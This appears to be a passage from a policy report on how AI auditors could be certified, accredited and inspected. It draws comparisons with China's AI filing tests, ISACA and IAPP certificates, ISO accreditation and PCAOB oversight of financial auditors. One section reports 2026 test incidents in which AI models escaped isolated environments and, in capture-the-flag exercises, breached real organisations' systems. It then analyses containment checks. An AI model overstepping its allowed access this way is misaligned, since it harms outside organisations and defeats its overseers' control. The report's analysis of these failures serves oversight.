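Neither this filing nor the Illinois statement contains evidence of whether the company can run a safe test. Any such evidence will come from the safety framework and the incident reports, which the state could have required without a register.

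The office could still do more than file reports. It will receive them from several developers and can compare them, which would be hard for a customer reading one company's website. If four developers describe how they keep a test separate from the internet and the fifth does not, a competent official would ask the fifth to explain. This depends on the office employing people who know why the omission matters.

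### Filing and testing in China

China comes closer to testing before entry. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The provider generally has to complete this process before launch, so it works more like a licence than a "filing", the usual translation of the Chinese term. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported 302 filed services by the end of 2024, and the number has grown since.

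In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that sets numerical targets for the assessment. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must also decline at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer. The last requirement prevents a provider from passing with a service that refuses everything. Providers may carry out the assessment themselves or hire someone else, and officials reportedly also test services with their own questions.

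Unlike the American disclosure and registration laws, this system scores the service it regulates. A provider that cannot control its service's answers will probably fail. But many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and other unacceptable speech, and a provider could pass largely by adding a good filter to somebody else's model. The score is therefore some evidence that a company can control its service's answers, but hardly any that it can protect the model's weights, discover a hidden capability or keep a dangerous experiment contained.

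### The testing failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading developers disclosed containment failures. According to Anthropic, OpenAI announced on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases.

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model is supposed to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden item. Instead, three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" that had connected the models to the open internet, according to bne IntelliNews'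 *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest incident happened in April and that Anthropic began the review on 23 July. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations and an outside evaluation partner on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that the company temporarily halted training, strengthened its security procedures and made organisational changes.

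OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, through a flaw that nobody had known about. Anthropic's models had an internet connection that they should not have had. A check could have found that connection, but it is much harder to check for an unknown flaw.

Anthropic employs many respected researchers and has published detailed safety policies for years. An official judging applicants by reputation would have ranked it near the top, and might well have been right about its research. But a company can be very good at designing a test of hacking ability and still make a mistake about the network on which the test runs. Different people may do the two tasks, and a reputation for the first is weak evidence of competence at the second.

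The incidents do not show that Anthropic is less competent than its rivals. Three known incidents in 141,000 runs is a small number, although even one could cause serious harm. Another developer that has reported none may have run safer tests, run fewer of them, or never looked for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents within two days of starting to search, which suggests that it could investigate well once it had a reason to, and that an earlier search might have found the April incident months sooner.

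SB 53 might not have brought these incidents to the state's attention. Its definition of a reportable incident centres on death, injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that show greatly increased risk. A configuration error that lets a model into a stranger's computer without hurting anyone could fall outside it. The definition mostly leaves out small failures, although officials trying to judge a developer's operational skill would probably learn more from frequent reports of these than from rare reports of disasters.

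### Whether a licence test would have caught the error

Most of the checks proposed in 2023 would probably have missed the configuration error. An official reviewing risk-management documents would have looked for a rule requiring dangerous tests to be isolated, but a system can be connected wrongly even when a good rule exists. A written examination might have established that the engineers knew why isolation matters, but people who know this can still enter the wrong setting or assume that a partner has checked it.

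Testing the model before release would not have helped much either, since the failures occurred during model tests. A licensing law that required more cyber evaluations, but no checks on how developers ran them, would have created more opportunities for the same mistake.

An inspection of past work could have found the problem, but a small random sample would probably have missed it. If each of the three incidents occupied a single run, an inspector who read 1,000 of the 141,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing even one of them. An inspector who searched all the records for outside connections would have done far better, as Anthropic's own review did, but would first have had to think of doing so.

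The most promising check is practical. Before a test, an examiner could ask the team to prove from inside the test environment that the environment cannot reach an outside address. In a harder version, the examiner would secretly leave a harmless connection open and see whether the team noticed before starting. A team that missed it would have failed at the job, whatever its members' qualifications. A regulator that did this on one of the affected environments before April would have had a good chance of exposing the mistake.

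The three models took part in different exercises, and a team that had passed an examination could still have set up its next test environment wrongly. A licence condition requiring an automatic connection check before every run would protect the public from this kind of error better than an occasional examination. The examination would still show whether the team understood what the check was for and what to do when it failed. Neither the check nor the examination would reliably have stopped the OpenAI models, because an environment can pass every known check and still contain an unknown flaw. Monitoring during the test, with someone ready to shut it down, would be more useful in that case.

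A regulator would also need to decide whom to examine. Anthropic's tests involved an evaluation partner, and the company said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which suggests that it thought the responsibility was shared. A licence could make a developer answerable for its contractors, but the examiner would still have to test any contractor who prepared the environment, because a developer's licence, like a lead auditor's certificate, is no evidence of a subcontractor's competence.

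## Certificates in AI auditing and the plans to accredit auditors

In the Californian example, the compliance firm's entry looked better than the specialists' because one employee had a certificate from a short online course. Auditors can earn more substantial certificates. ISACA, an international association for people who audit and manage information technology, offers the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). The IAPP, an association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, offers the AI Governance Professional (AIGP). Other bodies certify individuals as "lead auditors" under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

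Unlike California's register, ISACA and the IAPP both examine candidates. But their exams test knowledge, and a client has to look at the syllabus and question format to judge how closely that knowledge matches the work of a frontier audit.

### ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit

The AAIA supplements an older credential. According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, anyone with the association's Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) certificate may take it. Certified internal auditors and holders of accountancy qualifications from the United States, Britain, Japan and several other countries may also take it if their role focuses on IT audit or advice.

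ISACA's *Advanced in AI Audit Exam Candidate Guide* describes a two-and-a-half-hour exam of 90 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one best answer. Wrong answers carry no penalty. ISACA converts the number of correct answers to a score between 200 and 800. The pass mark is 450, which represents "the minimum standard of knowledge". Candidates who fail can try three more times within twelve months, paying $459 each time if they are ISACA members and $599 if not.

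The syllabus in ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* covers governance and risk (33 per cent of the examination), AI operations (46 per cent) and auditing tools and techniques (21 per cent). It also lists 23 tasks, 21 of which begin with "evaluate". Many of the tasks concern an organisation's own policies and programmes, such as how it approves changes to its AI or who has access to it. The syllabus would suit an internal auditor at a bank that has bought a system to assess loan applications.

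The syllabus has no topic on frontier models or on capabilities that a model conceals. The most relevant topics are testing techniques and AI-specific threats, two of the seven under AI operations. If ISACA spread the AI operations questions evenly across those seven topics, about six of the exam's 90 questions would cover testing techniques. A candidate could get all six wrong and still pass, because only the total score counts. She could also pass despite doing badly on the whole of auditing tools and techniques if she was strong on governance.

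Candidates can pass ISACA's multiple-choice exam without performing an audit. ISACA intends its questions to measure practical knowledge, and a good multiple-choice question can test more than vocabulary, for instance by describing some evidence and asking which conclusion it best supports. But the candidate chooses from four answers that include the right one, whereas an auditor who finds an odd entry in a developer's logs has to come up with the possible explanations herself, and they may all be wrong.

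The prerequisite makes up for some of this, since an AAIA holder has already earned an auditing or accountancy credential and probably has some experience of audits. The certificate would be particularly useful for the licensed accountants whom California exempts from its competence rules, because it would be some evidence that they know about AI.

To keep the certificate, a holder must maintain the older credential and complete ten hours of AI-related education a year, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*. O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in a US occupational database, lists renewal as every three years, with no further examination.

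### The IAPP's AI Governance Professional

The AIGP is open to a wider range of people. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) lists no earlier credential or work experience among its requirements, and recommends at least 30 hours of study. The examination consists of 100 multiple-choice questions, some of them about case studies, and 85 of the questions count towards the result.

| | AAIA | AIGP |
|---|---|---|
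| Prerequisite | CISA, or another listed audit or accountancy credential | None listed |
| Questions | 90, multiple choice | 100, multiple choice |
| Time | 2.5 hours | 2.75 hours |
| Pass mark | 450 on a scale of 200 to 800 | 300 on a scale of 100 to 500 |
| Main subjects | Governance and risk; AI operations; audit tools and techniques | Foundations; laws and standards; governing development; governing deployment and use |
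| Renewal | 10 hours of AI education a year | 20 education credits, which the study guide calls annual, and a fee or IAPP membership |
| Audit performed | No | No |

Neither pass mark is a percentage of correct answers. IAPP's *Certification FAQs* explains that a score of 300 does not mean 60 per cent, and that experts try out the questions and then decide how many correct answers are needed to pass. Candidates do not learn how many questions they answered correctly.

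One of the study guide's sample questions asks whether the input, output and functioning of an explainable AI system must be understandable to human beings, disclosed to them, designed by them or documented by them. Most people could probably answer correctly without 30 hours of study. A harder question asks which three of five measurements to track once a model is in use. A few samples are a poor guide to the difficulty of the whole examination, but they show that it tests whether candidates recognise the right concept.

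The AIGP certifies knowledge of governance and is not offered as a certificate for auditors. Its syllabus covers the design, training, testing and release of AI systems as well as laws specific to AI, so a holder may well know more than an AAIA holder about what the law requires of a frontier developer. She could help a company write its safety framework, but passing the examination is no evidence that she could judge the quality of the tests behind it.

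California's law does not define a "relevant" certification, so an auditor could probably list either certificate on the register. The IAPP makes its certificate holders promise to take on only work they can reasonably expect to complete with the necessary skill. Like California's duty to assemble a competent team, this promise relies on people to judge their own competence.

### The ISO standards, from the developer to the accreditation body

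ISO/IEC certificates bring in more organisations, each of which checks another. Suppose a frontier developer wants a certificate for its management of AI.

1. The developer sets up an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which it controls its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, contains the requirements for such a system.
2. A certification body sends auditors to check the system and, if satisfied, certifies the developer. ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what these certification bodies must do, including how they ensure that their auditors are competent.
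3. Some of the auditors may hold personal certificates from a different kind of body, one that certifies people. ISO/IEC 17024 is the standard for those bodies.
4. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) or the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, assesses both kinds of certifier. Accreditation bodies have a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17011.

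All four steps now exist in practice. BSI (2026), a British certification body, announced in March that ANAB had accredited it to certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to its British and Dutch accreditations. PECB (2026), which certifies people, gained UKAS accreditation on 18 August for its lead auditor and lead implementer certificates. Its competitor TRECCERT has ANAB accreditation for similar certificates and says it was the first in the world to have them accredited by any national body.

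None of these checks requires anyone to find a fault in a frontier model. They also concern different things, so their number can make them seem more thorough than they are.

| Who is checked | What the checker mainly looks at | What this shows about skill |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Policies, records and interviews about its management system | Whether it organises its AI work as the standard requires |
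| The individual auditor | Examination answers and any other requirements of the certificate | Knowledge of the standard and of auditing |
| The body that certifies people | How it writes, runs and marks its examinations | Whether a pass means what the body claims |
| The body that certifies organisations | Procedures, staff records, past files and sometimes an audit in progress | Whether it has a sound way to choose and supervise auditors |

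Only the examination for individual auditors involves marking a person's answers. Elsewhere, the checkers mostly infer competence from documents. A UKAS director, quoted by PECB, said that accreditation gives assurance that PECB's certificate schemes are "operated competently, consistently and impartially". An employer can therefore take accreditation as evidence that the examination was properly conducted, but not that it covered the skill the employer needs.

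A body that sells both a course and its examination has a reason to pass its customers. The IAPP reports that accreditation requires it to keep training and certification separate, so its instructors cannot see the examinations. That accreditation covers four of its privacy certificates but not the AIGP, although the IAPP's *Certification Candidate Handbook* (2025) says that the AIGP follows the same procedures. ISACA's guide also lists four accredited certificates, which do not include the AAIA.

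Accreditation assessors sometimes watch a certification body's auditors at work, which is the closest these arrangements come to an observed test of skill. An assessor can see whether an auditor asks sensible questions and follows up on the answers. But she does not normally know which faults the client's system contains, so she might not realise that the auditor has missed something important.

Reliance on documents is a particular weakness when auditing AI. Verma and colleagues report that developers in this fast-moving industry often treat documenting data and training as time-consuming and optional. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit may improve this, since a company must keep records to get the certificate, but the certificate will not show whether the tests described in those records are good.

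### A proposed programme for frontier auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a credential designed for frontier work. Their Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program would cover individuals and organisations. Individuals would begin with a foundational tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, which sounds fairly similar to the AAIA. They could then earn endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation, information security, biosecurity, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) or control (how to limit the harm if it does not).

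The endorsements are the main advance on the existing certificates. A developer could see that a proposed audit team had two people with information security endorsements and nobody with one in biosecurity, and could ask for a biologist before the work began. The AAIA would not reveal this gap, because it does not show which subjects each holder specializes in.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that accreditation for organisations could become compulsory in some settings, such as government procurement. Before buying AI for health or defence, a government might require an audit at a particular assurance level by auditors with particular accreditations. They do not specify which credentials each level would require. A plausible rule would require auditors to hold an endorsement in capability evaluation for any audit at the second level or above, where they have to reproduce some of the developer's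 own tests. People who only check records at the first level might need nothing beyond the foundational tier.

Auditors would answer to an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work, withdraw credentials and impose fines, and a government would have the final say over its standards. To prevent one country or industry from controlling it, several governments could appoint board members, and people from outside both AI and auditing would have substantial representation.

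Such a body could take years to create. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent analysis of audit quality. One measure they suggest is whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Frequent disagreement would be a clear sign of trouble, but agreement is harder to interpret because two auditors with the same training may overlook the same fault. They also suggest inspecting finished audits by having a second team repeat them, which has the same limitation unless there is some reason to think the second team is better.

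The proposal does not specify how auditors would earn these credentials, which are meant to indicate that an auditor has certain knowledge and skills. Assessors could check for these with a written exam, a review of past work or an observed test. A client would want to know which method was used, because a biosecurity endorsement might mean that a virologist had read about language models and passed a multiple-choice exam, or that she had elicited a dangerous capability from a model while an examiner watched.

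The proposal also does not specify how long a credential would last or who would examine the first examiners. New professions often solve the second problem by admitting established practitioners without a test. This would benefit the organisations already doing this work, whose staff would receive the first endorsements and might then set the requirements for later candidates.

The programme would also have to serve people with very different skill gaps. Brundage and colleagues hope to recruit graduate students and other academics, who have many of the necessary technical skills and might welcome the extra income. An examiner would learn little from testing a doctoral student in machine learning on how models work, because the student is more likely to be weak at handling evidence or resisting pressure from a client. An accountant would have the opposite problem. Separate tests would let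 candidates skip the material they already know, but would cost more to write than a single exam.

An existing certifier's rules could limit who can help design the new programme. The candidate agreement in the IAPP's handbook requires everyone who takes the AIGP exam to promise not to contribute to competing certification efforts for three years. If the IAPP considered the new programme a competitor, this would exclude some of the people most interested in AI credentials.

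### Certifying people or accrediting firms

A government that wants better auditors can start by certifying individuals or by accrediting the firms that employ them. The UK government, which published a *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025, can find examples of both under ISO/IEC 42001, where PECB certifies individual auditors and BSI is an accredited firm that audits organisations.

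Certifying people is easier to start than accrediting firms. An examiner can test one skill, such as finding security weaknesses, before anyone has agreed on what a complete frontier audit should include. Holders also keep their certificates when they change employers, and someone at a small firm can earn one and compete with the staff of a large consultancy. But clients buy audits from firms, and a firm with 200 employees can use one employee's certificate to advertise audits she has no part in.

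Accrediting firms deals with this better, because an assessor can look at how the firm assigns staff, supervises subcontractors and reviews draft findings. But the assessor needs a standard to judge the firm against. ISO/IEC 42006 provides one for audits of management systems, while frontier auditing has no agreed equivalent. The cost of accreditation could also discourage small specialist groups, which may be better at testing models than at writing quality manuals.

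In frontier auditing, it seems sensible to credential individuals first and firms later, provided that clients can tell which credentials the people who did the work held. An audit report could state who performed each important test and what relevant credential that person held. Illinois already requires reports to name the people involved, so this would be a small addition there. Firms would also gain much less from advertising the certificates of employees who did not work on the audit.

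### Syllabuses that go out of date

AI changes faster than professional examinations usually do. Brundage and colleagues warn that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities "transform within months". A widely used method for finding a model's hidden abilities could become obsolete while candidates are still answering exam questions about it.

The IAPP has responded by revising its examinations annually, changing about 10 to 15 per cent of the content each time. In 2025 it reorganised the AIGP syllabus from seven subject areas into four and added new material, according to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. A later revision extended the coverage of AI laws beyond the EU's AI Act. The revisions help new candidates, but people who passed earlier keep the same certificate. After four years of annual changes on this scale, the examination could differ by 40 to 60 per cent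 if each revision replaced different material.

Continuing education is supposed to fill the gap, but the AAIA requires only ten hours a year, little more than one working day. The requirement can also start late, because ISACA gives candidates five years after passing the exam to apply for the certificate, and the requirement begins in the calendar year after they receive it. Someone who passed in late 2025 could be certified in 2030 and not have to complete any AI education until 2031. Her older credential would have had its own education requirements in the meantime, but they might not have covered AI.

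A defender of these examinations could reply that much of auditing changes slowly. An auditor in 2035 will still need to know why she should not rely on a sample chosen by the client, and how to record evidence so that somebody else can check it. A written examination can test such principles once, and they should remain useful throughout a long career.

Techniques for testing frontier models change quickly, so a certifier could cover them with a separate credential that expires sooner. An endorsement in capability evaluation might last 18 months, with renewal requiring a new test on a recent model. Busy specialists would resent this, and examiners would also have to keep up with the field. But an endorsement with no expiry date would become less informative every year, while its entry on the register stayed the same.

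### Candidates who can ask a chatbot

A current chatbot can answer questions like the IAPP's samples in seconds. Candidates could use one to cheat, a problem accountancy firms were already dealing with in their own staff's examinations. It also raises the question of how much an examination of knowledge is worth when anyone can ask a chatbot for the answers.

ISACA and the IAPP let most candidates take their exams at home under remote supervision. The IAPP describes a home as an "inherently less-secure" place for a test. Its rules forbid extra screens and outside software. A proctor watches through the candidate's webcam but, according to its handbook, cannot see the exam content on the screen. ISACA also makes candidates hold up a mirror or phone to show the parts of the desk that the camera misses, and bans smart watches and smart glasses.

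These precautions probably stop casual cheating, but a determined candidate could still use a hidden camera and a small earpiece to get answers from an AI model. The obvious remedy is to hold examinations only in test centres, where staff can check for devices in person. ISACA already does this for AAIA candidates in India, mainland China and Hong Kong, so it could presumably extend the rule. The change would be hardest on candidates who live far from a centre. Until it does, a public register may not show whether a candidate took the examination at home or under closer supervision.

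A second objection would remain even if the examination were perfectly supervised. Auditors will use AI in their work, and the tasks in the AAIA syllabus include using it to plan, carry out and report on audits. If an AI assistant can supply the definition of data drift whenever an auditor needs it, memorising the definition no longer distinguishes a good auditor from a poor one.

Memorised knowledge is still useful to an auditor who works with an AI assistant. An auditor who knows nothing about data drift may not think to ask about it, and she will struggle to notice when the assistant gives a confident wrong answer. A closed-book examination can establish that she knows enough to supervise the assistant, which is a reasonable minimum for someone who will sign an audit report.

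A certifier could test the rest by letting every candidate use the same AI assistant, with no other help. The examiners would give them a long, untidy set of records from a fictional developer, in which the safety report does not quite match the test logs, and ask what they would tell the client. Candidates who pasted everything into the assistant and copied its summary would all produce much the same answer. A good auditor would check the summary against the logs, and might ask the developer for any missing runs. The examiners would have to write new cases regularly and try them on the latest models first, because a case that required human judgement one year might be easy for the assistant the next.

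## Financial auditors, who are examined, registered and inspected

An accountant who signs the audit of an American listed company is licensed by her state, normally after passing a long professional examination. Her firm is on a federal register kept by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body whose inspectors check the firm and may read her finished work. Brundage and colleagues modelled their "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB. This system has been running for more than twenty years, so there is some evidence of what each check achieves.

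### The examination and the register

To become a certified public accountant (CPA), a candidate takes four exams of four hours each. Three are compulsory and cover auditing, financial reporting, and tax and regulation. About half the marks in these three come from simulations, in which the candidate might work through a fictional company's invoices, ledgers and emails and decide which entries are wrong. The simulations are closer to an auditor's work than ISACA's multiple-choice questions, although candidates don't have to carry out an audit. States also require a set amount of college education and usually at least a year of experience.

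Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and barred firms not registered with it from auditing companies whose securities the American public can buy. To register, a firm must name its listed clients, state the fees they pay, describe its quality controls, list the accountants who work on these audits and disclose legal or disciplinary proceedings against them. It must also agree to cooperate with the board's investigations.

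This filing is fuller than the one California asks of AI auditors, but the board doesn't test the applicant's staff or watch them work before it registers the firm. The register is most useful to the PCAOB, because its inspectors can use the client lists to see which audits exist and choose which to inspect.

### How inspectors review an audit

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. In 2025, PCAOB staff inspected 143 firms and examined parts of 780 audits (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

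Audit firms have no say in which of their audits the PCAOB inspects. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes how inspectors choose them. At the annually inspected firms, inspectors picked about three quarters of the reviewed audits because of risk, for example because the client was a regional bank with hard-to-value assets. They picked most of the rest at random, and a small "target team" chose others to study emerging problems.

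Inspectors then choose a few areas of each audit, such as revenue, read the auditor's working papers on them and interview the team. If they still suspect a deficiency after discussing it, they send the firm a written comment, and the firm can reply. The firm has 30 days to challenge the draft report before the board. It can also ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that oversees the PCAOB, to review the final version before publication.

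The most serious findings, that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, go into Part I.A of the published report. For instance, the team might have relied on sales figures from the client's computer system without testing whether they were complete. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay private unless the firm fails to deal with them to the board's satisfaction within twelve months. The PCAOB (2026) published parts of two older reports for this reason in September.

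The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that a Part I.A finding does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. Firms often do more work after such a finding, and the PCAOB's staff say that this sometimes confirms the original opinion and sometimes uncovers an error. But a correct opinion is weak evidence of a good audit. Most companies' accounts are probably right, so an auditor who approved them without doing any work would usually give the correct opinion. Similarly, someone who gave every AI model a clean report without testing it would be right in a year when none of the models was dangerous.

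### Deficiency rates

The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. The 2023 figures come from the PCAOB's staff update and the later ones from Jha. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which together audit about 80 per cent of the US stock market by value.

| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, United States | 26% | 20% | 8% |
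| Six US members of global networks, including the Big Four | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected every three years | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

The Big Four's deficiency rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 16 per cent in 2021 and 26 per cent in 2022 before it improved, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

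These are not estimates for all audits, because inspectors pick some audits for risk. In 2024 the PCAOB expected a Part I.A finding in about 37 per cent of the audits it had picked for risk and only 19 per cent of those picked at random. In 2023 the figures were 40 and 39 per cent, so selection for risk can hardly explain that year's high rate. The rates also understate the problems, because inspectors read only parts of each audit and don't claim to find every deficiency, so some audits without a finding will have had serious ones.

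The differences between firms are more informative to someone consulting a register. In 2025 the rate was 8 per cent at the Big Four and 32 per cent at the small American firms, although all of them were registered and CPAs led their audits. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports rates of 34 per cent for BDO and 33 per cent for Grant Thornton, two large national firms. Differences in the firms' clients or in the audits inspectors chose may explain some of this variation, but seem unlikely to explain all of it. A company that compared only licences and registrations would not see it.

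### Whether the audits or the inspectors changed

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) doubts that the fall in the Big Four's combined deficiency rate, from 20 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025, is the great success for inspection it appears to be. EY's rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025. Based on the 64 EY audits inspected, the article estimates a 1 in 6,000 probability that the last drop was due to chance. If the Big Four's earlier trend had continued, their combined rate in 2025 would have been between 14 and 17 per cent.

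Real improvement at the firms could explain this. The PCAOB's staff attributed the previous year's smaller improvement to more in-person work, better training of junior staff and closer supervision, and these measures may take time to have their full effect. But the article notes that the SEC had cut the board's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its members. The dates on the four firms' reports were spread over nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four reports had the same date. The article suggests that the board may have removed findings after firms objected, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

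Figures from abroad slightly support the sceptics. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found slightly more audits with findings in 2025 than in 2024. The PCAOB's own rate for non-US members of the global networks also rose. This could reflect a more lenient attitude to the big American firms, but it could equally reflect an improvement only in the United States. In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the PCAOB was still trying to identify what had produced the results.

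A deficiency rate depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. The board could test this by giving current inspectors some files from 2023, with the original findings removed, and counting how many of those findings they made again. If they missed half, much of the apparent improvement would be due to inspectors finding fewer of the deficiencies. An AI regulator that planned to judge auditors by inspection would benefit from setting aside files for this test from its first year.

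### The PCAOB's position in late 2026

Congress nearly abolished the PCAOB in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have eliminated it, but the Senate removed the provision. The board keeps its statutory powers, but the SEC (2026) approved a budget of $362.1 million for 2026, 9.4 per cent less than the year before.

Auditors have also challenged the PCAOB's disciplinary powers in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The ruling encouraged people facing other regulators' in-house proceedings to object. On 30 September 2026, the federal district court in Washington ruled for the PCAOB in a case brought by two anonymous auditors the board was trying to discipline, according to Plotnick (2026), in *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*. Perera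 (2026), in *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority*, describes another lawsuit, filed in November by three accountants who object to flying to Washington at their own expense to comply with the board's demands.

The board has used its powers less since its leadership changed. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 actions against auditors by the PCAOB and SEC in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that the PCAOB finalised 28 auditing cases in 2025 before its chair left in July, and five afterwards. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB reorganised its enforcement staff into five units in November 2026, one of them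 called the Super Intelligence Unit.

Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's own assessments to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could direct inspectors to real problems and let them cover more audits, since a firm knows its clients better than any outsider. But a firm may miss a risk or choose not to report it, so random selection would become more important as a check. In June 2026 the board also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports.

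### BF Borgers

BF Borgers was a registered firm in Colorado with hundreds of listed clients. In May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged it and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with failures affecting more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The firm's work appeared in filings by 369 clients, and at least 75 per cent of those filings included audits or reviews that did not comply with PCAOB standards.

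According to the SEC's order, staff copied the previous period's working papers and changed the dates. The files recorded planning meetings and reviews that never took place. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted permanent suspension from practising before the SEC.

A harder examination would not have prevented this, because Borgers was a qualified accountant, and an auditor who knows how to do the work may still not do it. The PCAOB's staff update lists his firm among eight firms outside the global networks that received an annual inspection in 2023, yet it was still practising when the SEC acted in May 2024. Inspection may have contributed to the case, though the SEC credited its own staff.

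Comparing the firm's filings with its number of partners could have raised suspicion earlier. Borgers was the firm's only audit partner, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024). If he worked 2,000 hours a year and did nothing else, he would have had 5,000 hours over two and a half years for more than 1,500 filings, or less than three and a half hours each. A registry that recorded clients and partners together could flag such a firm automatically.

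The case also exposes a weakness in reviewing files, since an inspector who finds a record of a planning meeting may reasonably assume that the meeting took place. She could compare the file with the previous year's, or ask two team members separately what they discussed. In AI audits, the developer's server logs may be a better source. If an auditor claims to have spent six weeks attacking a model, the logs should contain the queries, and an inspector could compare them with the report without relying on the auditor's account.

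### Cheating at EY and KPMG

In June 2022 EY agreed to pay the SEC $100 million, then the largest penalty the SEC had imposed on an audit firm. Forty-nine of its audit staff had sent or received answer keys between 2017 and 2021 for the ethics exams that states require of CPAs. Hundreds more had cheated on tests in continuing education courses. When the SEC asked EY about cheating in 2019, the firm implied that it had no current problem, although an employee had just reported one, and it did not correct the answer.

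In a similar case in April 2024, the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, the board's largest penalty up to then. Over about five years, hundreds of staff, including partners, had shared answers to tests in mandatory training, and the firm had given investigators inaccurate information about it. The board also fined the former head of the firm's audit practice $150,000 and permanently barred him from working for a registered firm.

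Many of these people could probably have passed honestly and cheated only to save time. The cheating is therefore weak evidence that they were bad auditors, but it made their test results worthless as evidence of competence, because a client could not tell which passes were genuine.

The cheating concerned ethics papers and training tests, which people tend to treat as a formality, and not the main CPA papers, which candidates sit in supervised test centres. A new certifier for AI auditors should therefore spend its money on a few well-supervised examinations rather than make busy specialists click through dozens of short online ones. It also needs somebody outside the firm to run the examinations, because both firms had an interest in high pass rates and misled the regulator when it asked.

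### What research has found

Over many years, American states raised the education requirement for a CPA licence from 120 to 150 college credit hours, which usually means a fifth year of study. In many states the extra credits need not be in accounting. Because states adopted the rule at different times, John Barrios, in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022), could compare changes in states that had adopted it with changes in states that had not yet done so. He found that the rule reduced the number of new candidates by about 15 per cent. It deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones, and the accountants who qualified under it did no better on his measures of quality, such as their later careers and how well they wrote.

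Barrios did not measure audit errors, so the extra year might have had some benefit that he could not see. But that possibility is not enough to justify requiring an extra year from every candidate. Since 2025 a growing number of states have let candidates replace the fifth year with a second year of experience. Far fewer people have the skills needed for AI auditing, so turning away 15 per cent of them for no clear gain, as a compulsory master's degree might well do, would be more damaging.

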